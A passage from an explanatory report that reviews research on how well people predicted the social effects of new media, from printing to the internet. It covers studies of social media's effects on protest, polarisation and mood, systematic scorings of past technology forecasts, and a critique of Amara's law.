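Phones also helped people to protest. *Liberation Technology* (2020), by Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei, studied Africa from 1998 to 2012 in squares of about 55 km. Lightning damages phone masts, so coverage spread more slowly in places with frequent storms, which created a natural experiment. Phones made no clear difference in good years, but when economic growth fell by four percentage points, protests per person rose by between 8% and 23% more in places with full coverage than in places with none. Most of the phones were simple ones used for calls and text messages, so the result is better evidence about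 cheap communication than about the internet.

Some evidence on social media in particular comes from Russia. The founder of VK, the country's largest network, first recruited users among his fellow students in St Petersburg, and it caught on earlier in the cities they came from. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) used this accidental head start to show that VK increased the protests of 2011. *Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2019) used the same method and found that VK also increased ethnic hate crime, but only in cities where nationalism was already strong. Radio's effect in Nazi Germany had also depended on local prejudice.

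Most experts were therefore right to doubt that the internet would make people more tolerant, but it did not always make them less tolerant. In Bosnia, Asimovic and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, paid people to leave Facebook during the week that commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left ended up with a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than those who stayed, perhaps because offline they mostly met members of their own group. American support for same-sex marriage rose from about 40% in 2008 to 67% in 2020, and Boese thinks online communities helped.

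Researchers disagree most about polarisation in the United States. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three co-authors recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and paid a randomly chosen group to leave the site for four weeks. Those who left gained about an hour of free time a day and knew less about the news. Their views on political issues became somewhat less polarised, but they disliked the other party no less. A much larger trial before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users, found almost no effect on polarisation (Allcott and colleagues 2024, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*).

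Newer trials have changed people's feeds instead of removing them. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 campaign. After ten days of seeing fewer hostile posts about the other party, people felt about two points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. Over seven weeks, people who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on some issues. Those who switched away from it did not move back, possibly because they kept following the accounts it had led them to.

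This last result suggests why paying people to leave social media for a month may have so little effect. Opinions formed over ten years of using it may not disappear in four weeks, and those who leave still live among people who stayed. But Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, found that polarisation had grown most among older Americans, who used the internet least. Social media probably contributed something to polarisation, but cable television and the parties began contributing earlier.

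### Mood and attention

Researchers began to measure the internet's effect on mood almost at once. Robert Kraut's study of newly connected families in Pittsburgh appears in the Elon database. His paper *Internet Paradox* (1998) reported that people who used the internet more became slightly lonelier and more depressed. When he followed up many of the same people a few years later, most of these effects had disappeared.

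Facebook's early history allows a better test, because it opened to American colleges one at a time between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin 2022) compared health surveys from colleges that got Facebook sooner and later. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. Leaving Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations in the 2018 trial and by 0.06 in the 2020 trial, while leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04 (Allcott and colleagues 2025, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*).

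*The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu and colleagues, 2025) combined ten trials with about 4,700 participants and found no significant effect of abstinence on either outcome. Many of these trials lasted only a week or two, when people may still have missed their friends online. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that growing up with social media harms adolescents, especially girls, far more than these trials of adults suggest. Candice Odgers and other critics reply that the correlations among adolescents are small and that unhappy children may simply go online more. The trials of adults can't settle this disagreement, and the evidence doesn't support a strong claim in either direction.

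A larger harm may come from people having to take part because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they valued TikTok, with real money at stake. The average student wanted $59 to give it up for four weeks while others kept using it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at the college, including themselves, give it up.

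The experts agreed most widely that the internet would make people smarter, and this may be the prediction they got most wrong. In the 2023 survey of adult skills by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, literacy had risen over about a decade in only two countries, Denmark and Finland, and had stagnated or fallen in the rest. No one has shown that the internet caused this, but the results are hard to reconcile with people having become smarter.

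The writer Nicholas Carr, who had worried in 2008 that Google was making people stupid, told Vogels and colleagues that research had supported him. He cited experiments in which merely having a phone nearby reduced people's ability to think, but a replication by Ruiz Pardo and Minda (2022), *Reexamining the "brain drain" effect*, did not find this. Castelo and colleagues (2025) provided better evidence in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*, a trial with 467 people who agreed to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. Their attention improved by about as much as it usually declines over ten years of ageing, and their mood improved too. However, only about a quarter kept the block on most of the time, and all had volunteered because they wanted to cut down.

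### Scores and missed effects

| Claim | Kind of effect | Verdict | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No database will replace the daily newspaper (Stoll, 1995) | Direct | Not borne out for most readers | Underestimate |
| No CD-ROM will replace a competent teacher (Stoll, 1995) | Direct | Borne out | About right |
| No network will change how government works (Stoll, 1995) | Derivative | Partly borne out | Underestimate |
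| The internet will collapse in 1996 (Metcalfe, 1995) | Direct | Not borne out | Overestimate of its fragility |
| Governments' online border controls will fail (Barlow, 1996) | Derivative | Not borne out | Overestimate |
| Children will not know what nationalism is by 2017 (Negroponte, 1997) | Derivative | Not borne out | Overestimate |
| Distance will not affect the cost of communication (Cairncross, 1997) | Direct | Borne out | About right |
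| Any work with a screen can go anywhere (Cairncross, 1997) | Direct | Partly borne out | Overestimate |
| Access to information will be the greatest force ever for development (Cairncross, 1997) | Derivative | Not borne out so far | Overestimate |
| The internet's growth will slow drastically (Krugman, 1998) | Direct | Not borne out | Underestimate |
| Its economic effect will be no greater than the fax machine's by 2005 (Krugman, 1998) | Derivative | Not borne out | Underestimate |

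Grossman says that almost everyone in the 1990s failed to predict how dominant mobile phones would become. She thinks people who had started with big monitors and real keyboards found it hard to imagine giving them up.

Cascio was right that most forecasters overlooked emotion, but Justin Hall, who kept one of the first online diaries, did not. In 1995 he wrote of advertisers, "They will know us, and they will manipulate us." He expected them to do this through personalised mail, and thought people would end up hating both the internet and themselves. No known forecaster of the early 1990s described a feed that learns what keeps each person looking at it.

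Hardly anyone predicted that moving classified advertisements online would affect elections. Craigslist, a website where people post notices mostly for free, opened in one American city after another from the mid-1990s. Djourelova, Durante and Martin found in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (2024) that after Craigslist arrived, papers that had relied on classified advertising cut their staff, and political editors were especially likely to lose their jobs. The papers printed less about politics, readers interested in politics gradually stopped reading them, and more people there voted for the same party in every race.

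## What have systematic studies of old technology forecasts found?

A few researchers have tried to avoid survivorship bias by choosing a period, a book or a group of forecasters and scoring every forecast clear enough to check. Their results range from under 10% correct to nearly 90%, largely because the researchers disagree about what counts as correct.

### Wise's predictions of 1890 to 1940

One of the largest of these studies is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), by the American historian George Wise. It compared about 1,500 predictions by Americans, made in the years when radio and television arrived, with what had happened since. Fewer than half succeeded, even though Wise counted a prediction as a success if it had come true or was coming true. This rule was generous because it allowed for almost any error in timing.

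Expertise helped forecasters very little. People with general technical knowledge did slightly better at most, and specialists did no better in their own field than outsiders. In *Forecasting the Internet* (2002), Constance Ledoux Book of Elon University describes a later test in which high school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to anticipate which technologies would succeed.

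Wise also found that people who expected things to stay the same were right about as often as people who expected change. Popular lists of failed predictions give a different impression because they leave out the sceptics who were right.

His most important result here is that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This gap could arise even if effects are no harder to judge, because a prediction about a machine's effects usually fails if nobody builds the machine. Suppose half of the machines that forecasters predict get built, and half of their predictions about the effects of those machines are correct. Then only a quarter of all their predictions about effects will come true, although they are equally good at both tasks. A fairer test would use only technologies that did arrive, and of these, researchers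 have studied the telephone most closely.

### Pool and the telephone

Ithiel de Sola Pool, who made the 1968 forecast about linked computer records, later worked with his students to collect what people had written between 1876 and the Second World War about the telephone's social effects. He wanted to know who had foreseen the effects and how. They published their findings in *The Social Impact of the Telephone* (1977), and Pool expanded them in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983).

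Alexander Graham Bell predicted how the telephone would develop very well. In March 1878 he wrote from London to the organisers of a new telephone company, proposing to run wires from houses, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them. He compared this to the networks of gas and water pipes that large cities already had. He thought wires would later join the central offices of different cities. The first commercial exchange had opened in Connecticut only two months earlier, with 21 subscribers, and most telephones still connected just two places.

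Theodore Vail, whom Bell's company hired as general manager that year, also saw the telephone's potential. He had run the Railway Mail Service, so he knew how a national network worked. History of Computer Communications' *Vail Joins the Bell Telephone Company* describes how Bell's backer Gardiner Hubbard, who demonstrated his two telephones at every opportunity, won Vail over during a tour of the mail system.

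An assistant postmaster general thought Vail was making a mistake by giving up a good career. In a letter quoted by American Heritage, he warned that within a year or two there would be more telephone companies than sewing machine companies. He was wrong about Vail's prospects. Thousands of telephone companies did open, but much later than he predicted, after Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894.

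According to Book, Pool found that the best forecasters considered the technology and the market together, and that most people who wrote about the telephone did little market analysis. Bell and Vail needed to know both what the wires could do and what customers would pay for. Considering both is sensible, but the evidence that it improves forecasts is weaker than it looks, because Bell and Vail spent years making their forecasts come true, and a promoter whose company failed would have left fewer papers for Pool to find. Videotex planners also studied both costs and customers, and their forecasts were badly wrong.

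In 1878 William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, said that Americans needed the telephone more than the British, who had plenty of messengers and errand boys. This was a reasonable view of the market, and it seemed right for a generation, since in 1914 Americans still had about five times as many telephones per person. But it went out of date as errand boys became scarcer and telephones became cheaper.

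Elon University lists the effects that Pool found people expecting. The table scores some of them together with the individual forecasts.

| Claim | Kind of effect | Verdict | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges will connect any two places in a city, and later different cities (Bell, 1878) | Direct | Borne out | About right |
| Britain has less need of telephones because it has messengers (Preece, 1878) | Direct | Borne out for a generation, then not | Underestimate |
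| People hundreds of miles apart will see each other as they talk (the journalist Kate Field, 1878) | Direct | Borne out, over a century later | About right |
| Doctors, police and firefighters will find it useful | Direct | Borne out | About right |
| It will create new jobs | Direct | Borne out | About right |
| The post will lose business | Derivative | Not borne out: American mail grew until about 2000 | Overestimate |
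| It will defeat crime | Derivative | Not borne out | Overestimate |
| It will bring world peace | Derivative | Not borne out | Overestimate |

The forecasters who were right mostly described a specific person making a call, such as a patient who needed a doctor. The hopes about crime came from journalists and reformers rather than from the people who built the telephone system or the police, who would have known that burglars could use telephones too.

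Pool noticed that the telephone often had opposite effects at once. A forecast that mentioned only one of them could therefore be correct but misleading. The telephone let a company move its managers from the factory to a city skyscraper, but also let families and shops move out to the suburbs. It spared people unexpected visits from relatives and salesmen, but exposed them to unwanted calls and to operators who listened in.

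Pool and his students were disappointed to find so few serious forecasts of social effects, even from historians and sociologists. Visionary writing about the telephone stopped once many homes had one, roughly when its wider effects would have started to appear. People discussed the internet's effects on institutions more than the telephone's. Book sorted 244 predictions from 1993 to 1995 by Pool's method but did not score them. Many were about what public access to information would do to democracy, economies and relations between countries.

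### Official and professional forecasts

Ogburn's 1937 federal report on future inventions is a stricter test of expert forecasting than old newspapers are, because its contributors were trying to help the government plan. Inouye and Süsskind (1977) call it "the first modern technology assessment" in the title of their study.

Most of the thirteen inventions the report singled out became important, including plastics, air conditioning and synthetic rubber. Two that remained minor were petrol made from coal and "tray agriculture", the growing of crops in water instead of soil. One good question it raised about indirect effects was whether the mechanical cotton picker would drive surplus workers from the South into northern and western cities. Millions of black Southerners did move there over the next thirty years, though many left before the machines were common, because of segregation and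 wartime jobs.

The report's greatest weakness is what it left out, which a score for the thirteen inventions would not show. It missed nuclear power, antibiotics, jet airliners and electronic computers, all of which existed within twenty years. Its contributors could hardly have foreseen nuclear power, because nuclear fission was not discovered until December 1938. They had a better chance with antibiotics and jets, since Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929 and Frank Whittle first ran his jet engine in April 1937.

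*The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, contained the list of 100 "very likely" innovations that Krugman later checked. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to judge the list.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how judges rated 100 of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. Each judge independently marked every forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener were thinking. About 45 forecasts passed, meaning their average mark was 2 or lower. The best included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the worst included human hibernation and the use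 of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than this. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but this is unlikely given their next list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, so the odds could be as high as five to one in favour, a probability of 83%. They must have thought the innovations on the main list were more probable than that.

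The forecasts' accuracy varied greatly by subject. Albright divided them into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with about half or fewer in every other field. He attributes this difference to steady trends. In 1967 people could already see that computing and communication equipment was becoming more capable and cheaper every year. Lower costs let more people experiment with it, which led to further improvements, so the trends continued.

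The difference is probably real, although the nine fields average only eleven forecasts each, so a few changed verdicts would alter the percentages a lot. His explanation is harder to use in advance. Aircraft had also been getting steadily faster for sixty years by 1967, but the speed record for a jet aircraft has stood since 1976. A forecaster looking for long, steady trends in 1967 would have found both trends and needed some other reason to trust one more than the other.

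A forecaster can also get the trend itself wrong. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. It was actually rising by about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and the increase did not speed up as he predicted.

### Why do the scores differ so much?

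In 2013, Fye and colleagues published a US Defense Department-funded study of about 300 technology forecasts. They counted a forecast as successful if the predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, mostly by governments and international bodies, and was able to check 435. Of these, 35% succeeded, and the rate was much the same at ten years as at more than twenty. For technology forecasts alone, the rate was 37%.

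Mullins calculated that random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time, and concluded that every forecasting method beat guessing. That conclusion is too generous to forecasts based on expert opinion, which succeeded only 17% of the time in that comparison. The statistical test only failed to show that they were worse than guessing. All but one of these expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, which predicted, among other things, that soldiers would one day carry light rocket weapons, although they had carried bazookas since 1942. Forecasts that extended a measured trend did best, succeeding just under half the time, which supports Albright.

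*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) reported a much more favorable result. Kott and Perconti collected 81 statements about land warfare in or around 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge them. A technology counted as available if, by 2020, a tested prototype existed in any country, a company offered it for sale, or someone was using it experimentally. The judges could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1.

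Kott and Perconti chose this rule because armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it, so sales would be a poor guide to technical progress. But they also made the test easier by not asking whether the technology was widely adopted. They dropped statements too vague to judge, and they note that they did not count important technologies the forecasters had missed. When they asked instead whether each forecast pointed to a promising field of research, the score rose to 89%. Like Albright, they found that forecasts about information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, did better than forecasts about vehicles, guns and armour (0.87 versus 0.65).

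Gilfillan's forecast of 1912 shows how much these rules matter. He predicted that most homes would have a home theatre within twenty years, but most American homes did not have a television until 1954. Under Wise's rule the forecast would count as correct, because it eventually came true. It would count as wrong under Mullins's rule, which allows a twenty-year forecast to miss by only six years, because it missed by 22. Under Kott and Perconti's rule it would count as correct, because experimental television stations were on the air by 1932.

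| Scored by | Forecasts | Rule for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | About 1,500, from 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100, from 1967 | Good and timely, by the average of eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Within 30% of the predicted time | 38% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, on many subjects | Within 30% of the predicted time | 35% |
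| Kott and Perconti | 81, from the 1990s | Technology ready by 2020 | 76% |

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, discussed on his blog Cold Takes how well Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had predicted the future. He had chosen these science fiction writers because they were famous for their stories, not for the accuracy of their predictions. Arb Research, a research firm, searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and hired people to score them. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time, and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, whose predictions were detailed and far from obvious. In 1964, for example, Asimov wrote that people in 2014 would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books.

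Some of the verdicts are debatable. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The scorers marked this wrong because they thought he meant travel for ordinary people. If he meant any space travel, he was right, since the first astronaut flew in 1961. At first the scorers accepted his prediction that a continent-wide electronic brain would control all aircraft, but they changed the verdict to ambiguous after a reader objected.

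Asimov did far worse in an earlier comparison of experts with psychics (Center for Inquiry, 1997), in which he was the only expert to score zero. The experts made about seven predictions each on average, so his score may have been mostly bad luck. Overall, 16% of the experts' predictions and 6% of the psychics' were hits, a difference that could be due to chance. With partial hits included, the figures were 35% and 14%, a clearer lead for the experts.

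The widest disagreement is over Kurzweil. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with getting 86% of 147 predictions right, but under a strict reading of the list that Diamandis cited, the figure is 7%. By the same strict standard, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, and Steve Yegge, a software engineer who wrote about his own industry, 50%. Yegge's score is poor evidence for the value of expertise, because he was chosen for his good record.

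The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* summarises an article by Paul Crabtree, who found about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) at least partly right. Wells did foresee motorways and the merging of the cities between Boston and Washington, but his score is also high because "at least partly right" is a much easier standard than Mullins's. None of these percentages fully accounts for how difficult the predictions were, so they can't show whether Wells was a better forecaster than Kahn.

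### Do forecasters foresee machines better than their consequences?

Muehlhauser wrote a short post, *Futurism's Track Record* (2014), before most of his work on this subject, giving his impressions from reading many old technology predictions. He thought respectable opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become technically possible. He thought futurists judge this much better but often expect things too soon, and that they show little ability to predict long-term social consequences or which workable inventions people will buy.

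The studies give only limited support to his high opinion of futurists' technical judgement. Kott and Perconti's forecasters did well under a scoring rule that tests almost only feasibility. But more than half of the innovations Kahn and Wiener predicted failed to appear on time, and at least one of these, hibernation for months, failed because the technology had not been developed, rather than because customers didn't want it.

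Wise's results also count against the claim that cautious, respectable people almost always underestimated what was possible, because those who predicted no change did no worse than those who predicted change. Mobile telephones are a better example for Muehlhauser. Andrew Odlyzko agrees in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that most technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but he says the success of wireless telephony surprised even some of its promoters.

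Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. But one can only measure how many years off a forecast was if the event eventually happened, and more than two-fifths of the forecasts had not come true. Many of those may have been too optimistic, so this result does not refute Muehlhauser.

His claim about social consequences has the best support, though from fewer studies than one might expect. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* defines technology forecasting as predicting an invention's arrival, characteristics, performance and spread. That definition omits social effects, and most of these researchers didn't score forecasts of them. Kott and Perconti excluded forecasts of how armies would fight in 2020, although they thought many of these were remarkably good.

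Mullins did score forecasts about society, but few concerned the effects of a technology. Only 18% of the economic forecasts succeeded, while those about population did slightly better than those about technology, at 41%. Populations change slowly, and most people who will be adults in twenty years have already been born. How steadily something changes therefore seems to matter more to a forecast's success than whether the forecast is about people or machines.

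Wise measured the gap directly, but some of it must come from predictions about machines that never appeared. Pool's work avoids this problem because everyone he studied was writing about the telephone, which already existed and which millions of people went on to use. They were good at predicting who would call whom, but much worse at predicting how those calls would affect crime, the post or relations between countries.

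## Did contemporaries overestimate or underestimate the effects, and why?

The record for the five main media is much like the telephone's. Of the 65 scored claims about printing, the telegraph, radio, television and the internet, 31 were overestimates, 13 were underestimates and 17 were about right. The other four were too loose or too hard to measure to grade for size.

| Medium | Commerce | Politics | War and peace | Education and culture | Private life |
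|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | 1 right; missed: growth of ports | 1 over, 1 under; missed: witch trials | – | 3 over, 1 under; missed: national languages | – |
| Telegraph | 3 over, 1 right; missed: futures trading | 1 over, 1 right; missed: news agency monopolies | 2 over; missed: codebreaking | – | 2 under |
| Radio | 1 over, 1 right; missed: cheap parts for computers | 2 over, 1 under; missed: relief money | 2 over, 1 under | 1 over, 1 right | 1 under |
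| Television | 1 under | 1 over, 1 right; missed: lower turnout | 1 over, 1 right | 2 over, 1 right | 2 right, 1 under; missed: position of Indian wives |
| Internet | 7 over, 1 right, 2 under | 3 over, 1 under; missed: loss of local political news | 1 over | 2 right | 4 right, 1 under; missed: feeds that learn |
| All five | 11 over, 4 right, 3 under | 8 over, 2 right, 3 under | 6 over, 1 right, 1 under | 6 over, 4 right, 1 under | 6 right, 5 under |

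Some claims could go in more than one column. Here, claims about newspapers count as commerce, the church as politics, genocide as war, and how much people would want to use a medium as private life.

Fifteen of the 61 grades are doubtful. Eleven of these are for claims that were only partly borne out. The other four are for Trithemius and Metcalfe, who predicted how long paper and the internet would last rather than their social effects; Baran's panel, which was wrong only about the date; and Sarnoff's 1916 memo, whose wording is uncertain. Without these fifteen, there are 21 overestimates, 9 underestimates and 16 claims that were about right. Overestimates outnumber underestimates by a little over two to one whether or not the doubtful grades are included.

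That ratio covers only these claims, not everything people thought at the time, because bold predictions are more likely to survive than dull ones. Several of the overestimates also make the same prediction, that the new medium would bring peace.

### Which effects did people get wrong?

The clearest difference is that contemporaries usually overestimated derivative effects but not direct ones. Of the 27 claims about direct effects, 12 were about right, 8 were overestimates and 7 were underestimates, so the errors had no consistent direction. Of the 34 graded claims about derivative effects, 5 were about right, 23 were overestimates and 6 were underestimates. The contrast is sharper without the doubtful entries, since 12 of the 18 remaining direct claims were about right and 19 of the 28 derivative ones were overestimates.

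Wise found a similar gap, which may partly reflect machines that nobody built. That explanation doesn't apply here, because all five media arrived. A better objection is that the derivative claims were bigger. The five derivative claims that turned out about right were mostly modest. For example, Sarnoff forecast that candidates' looks would matter more, which only required voters to notice what was on the screen.

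Nobody in the sample overestimated an effect on private life. Four of the five underestimates of such effects came from people who doubted that the public had much use for the medium, including Thoreau on the telegraph and Krugman on the internet. They may have misjudged how much people enjoy casual conversation.

Contemporaries tended to overestimate both moral improvement and changes to institutions. All nine claims that a medium would make people more peaceful, united or wise were overestimates. Seven claims overstated the change to a named institution, such as the papacy, the university or the two-party system, while only four understated it.

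Most of the effects that forecasters missed were changes in institutions. Forecasters asked whether an institution would survive, and it usually did, but it worked differently afterward. Newspapers survived the telegraph but became less partisan. Congress survived television, but fewer people voted in midterm elections. These changes were large enough for economists to measure decades later, but too undramatic for anyone to have written a column about them beforehand.

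### The promise of peace

Five of the nine moral promises were about peace between nations. Elon University's *About the Imagining the Internet Center* notes that people expected world peace from the telegraph, radio, the telephone and television, and then from the internet in the early 1990s. In October 1993 the technology writer Harley Hahn called the Net "our best hope, in fact, our inevitable hope" for a world where everybody got along. Another entry in Elon's database, from June 1995, makes only the more cautious prediction that an exchange of ideas and knowledge of other cultures favours peace. Printing may be the exception, since its most excited admirers looked forward to the defeat of the Turks or the pope.

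The promise that better communication would bring peace rests on a theory, usually unstated, that nations fight because they misunderstand each other. The War of 1812 partly fits this theory, but France and Prussia understood each other's demands quite well in 1870. Long-range communication also helps people pick fights, make secret plans and coerce one another, as Inverse points out in writing about Marconi's prediction, and the Zimmermann telegram is an example of all three.

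The idea survived so many failures because each medium could do something the previous one could not, which let its admirers treat the earlier disappointment as irrelevant. Hahn, for example, argued that the Net gave people far more potential to communicate than newspapers, radio and television had.

The promise that faster communication would prevent war is more plausible in a much narrower form. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the next year the two governments set up a direct teleprinter line for emergencies. Nobody can show that the line prevented a war, but it addressed the danger that two leaders who both wanted to avoid war might fail to tell each other so in time.

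### Too soon, or simply too much?

A forecast that seems to overestimate the size of an effect may instead have expected it too soon, as did most forecasts of how fast people would adopt a medium. Eleven such forecasts for television and computer networks were precise enough to grade for timing. Nine predicted adoption too early, two were about right and none was too late. This count somewhat exaggerates the bias, because sceptics seldom name a year and their forecasts therefore can't be graded. For example, the Chicago engineer who could not imagine a million television sets gave no date.

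The federal report of 1937 shows the same pattern. *Technology and Australia's Future* (Williamson, Nic Raghnaill and colleagues, 2015) summarises how Steven Schnaars and his co-authors scored the federal report's thirteen inventions. About three-quarters went on to have a strong or moderate impact, but 62% took longer than expected to reach the market. Only 27% of the social implications the report predicted were correct. Not every set of forecasts leans towards optimism, however. US Army scientists and engineers judged 104 technology forecasts from the early 1990s and found them split almost evenly between about right, too high, too low, and wrong or missing altogether.

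The forecasts about society are different, because most of the 31 overestimates are still too high. Only two were merely early: shopping and banking from home, and working from home. Bussi's library for the poor might count as a third, since cheap paperbacks and public libraries more or less provided it after five centuries.

Amara's law says that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, whose own forecasts of home information services were too high for the short run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978, but Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* reports that it is unclear when he first said it and that his colleagues suggest the 1960s or 1970s. Futility Closet also quotes Licklider, who in 1965 was already calling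 a similar saying "a modern maxim". Licklider's version contrasted one year with five or ten, and concerned what people could get done rather than the effects of technology. Bill Gates contrasted two years with ten in a 1996 book, according to WIST (2023).

Amara's version cannot be refuted because he gave no number of years, so any disappointment can be assigned to the short run and any success to the long run. It could be tested if the short run meant the ten years after a forecast and the long run meant thirty years or more. Forecasts that were too low for the first ten years would then count against the first half of the law, and forecasts that were still too high after thirty years would count against the second.

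| Medium | Forecasts for the next ten years | Forecasts judged after thirty years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | No dated forecasts | Too low for religious division, too high for the fall of the papacy |
| Telegraph | Too high for the 1858 cable, right for cotton prices in 1866 | Too high for peace and for calmer financial markets |
| Radio | About right for sales of sets, too high for peace | Too low for the size of the audience, too high for unity and dialects |
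| Television | Too high for ownership in 1932, too low in 1939 | Right for home entertainment, too high for peace and for the end of theatres |
| Internet | Too high for videotex, too low from Krugman in 1998 | Right for universal messaging, too low for the decline of newspapers, too high for the failure of border controls |

The first half of the law fits television before the war and computer networks before the web, but not radio's sales or the internet of the late 1990s. The second half fits no medium consistently. Some long-range forecasts of technology were very good. In *Foreseeing the Future*, Clarke (1962) predicted electronic mail, remote work and cheap long-distance calls, although American Heritage reprinted his essay because it turned out so well.

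Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) makes a sensible economic argument for the law. It attributes the early disappointment to friction, because a new product has to get through purchasing departments, compatibility checks, training and users who like their old routines. It attributes the later surprises to accumulation, as many firms and users experiment and build on one another's results. Its best example is digital music. MP3 files made it easy to send songs over a network, and Napster showed that people wanted them, but there were no licences or good ways to pay. For some years the technology seemed only to have damaged the industry. Then firms agreed on standards and royalties, Apple sold songs through iTunes, and streaming services eventually changed how people found and paid for music.

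This explains how underestimates can happen, but we can choose music as an example only once we know it succeeded. Videotex met the same frictions and never recovered outside France. People overestimated it in both the short run and the long run. Amara's law probably seems truer than it is because people apply it to technologies they already know became important.

Defenders of the law could fairly reply that a forecaster who misses an effect altogether has underestimated it completely. The total effect of printing, including standard languages and the growth of ports, might well exceed what anyone in 1470 imagined. Most people who quote the law may have this total in mind. But nobody knows how to add those effects together, so this version of the law can't be tested.

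### Why the same mistakes recur

Geels and Smit (2000), in *Failed technology futures*, identified seven features that many past forecasts of information technology's effects on traffic and transport got wrong or neglected. Licklider and Taylor's prediction that people would seldom make business trips is a forecast of this kind. According to van der Duin, Trott and Ortt (2024), in *Failed technology management*, Geels and Smit concluded that forecasters often overlook or misjudge the social changes a new technology requires. Anderson and Stoneman (2009), in *Predicting the socio-technical future (and other myths)*, draw on Geels and Smit and one other study to blame three habits: treating technology as the main cause of social change, understanding social trends poorly, and assuming that progress follows a straight line.

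The history of the five media suggests that people underestimate a new medium partly because they take it for a better version of an old one and overlook uses the old one never had. Marconi's company, for example, thought of wireless as a telegraph without the wire, and so saw it as a fault that anyone could receive the signals.

Forecasters also imagine one thing changing while the rest of society stays the same. Foxe, for instance, gave too little thought to what Catholics would do with their presses. Opponents, competitors and governments all respond to a new medium, and their responses usually reduce its effect. Part of the difficulty may be psychological. Williamson and colleagues quote an older observation that people asked to finish a story write a rich ending if it is set in the past but a sketchy one if it is set in the future. Sun-ha Hong similarly argues that promoters of today's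 "smart" devices recycle decades-old predictions, along with an unchanging picture of how people live together.

Forecasters also paid too little attention to money and regulation. The statisticians who expected 11 million American television sets by 1942 did not allow for how long regulators would take to permit advertising. Without advertising, stations had little money for programmes, so people had little reason to buy a set.

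Another habit is to expect people to seek instruction when they mostly want company and entertainment, as the planners of Minitel did.

Finally, many forecasters had a commercial interest in the medium. A promoter will exaggerate a medium's effects to investors and play them down to the people it might put out of business. Sarnoff's reassurance to Hollywood is an example of the latter.

These explanations are easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Sarnoff's prediction of a radio music box was one of the best in the collection, even though it seems to show two of the errors. He compared the radio to a piano or phonograph, and he worked for a company that would profit. A forecaster who avoided all five errors would probably do better, but no one has shown by how much.

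### The cycle of panics

So far, the hopes have proved to be poor predictions, and many historians and psychologists think the fears were no better. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) argues that alarm about each new medium follows the same pattern, and that researchers learn surprisingly little from one panic to the next. She names the cycle after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to roll a boulder up a hill forever because it rolled back down each time.

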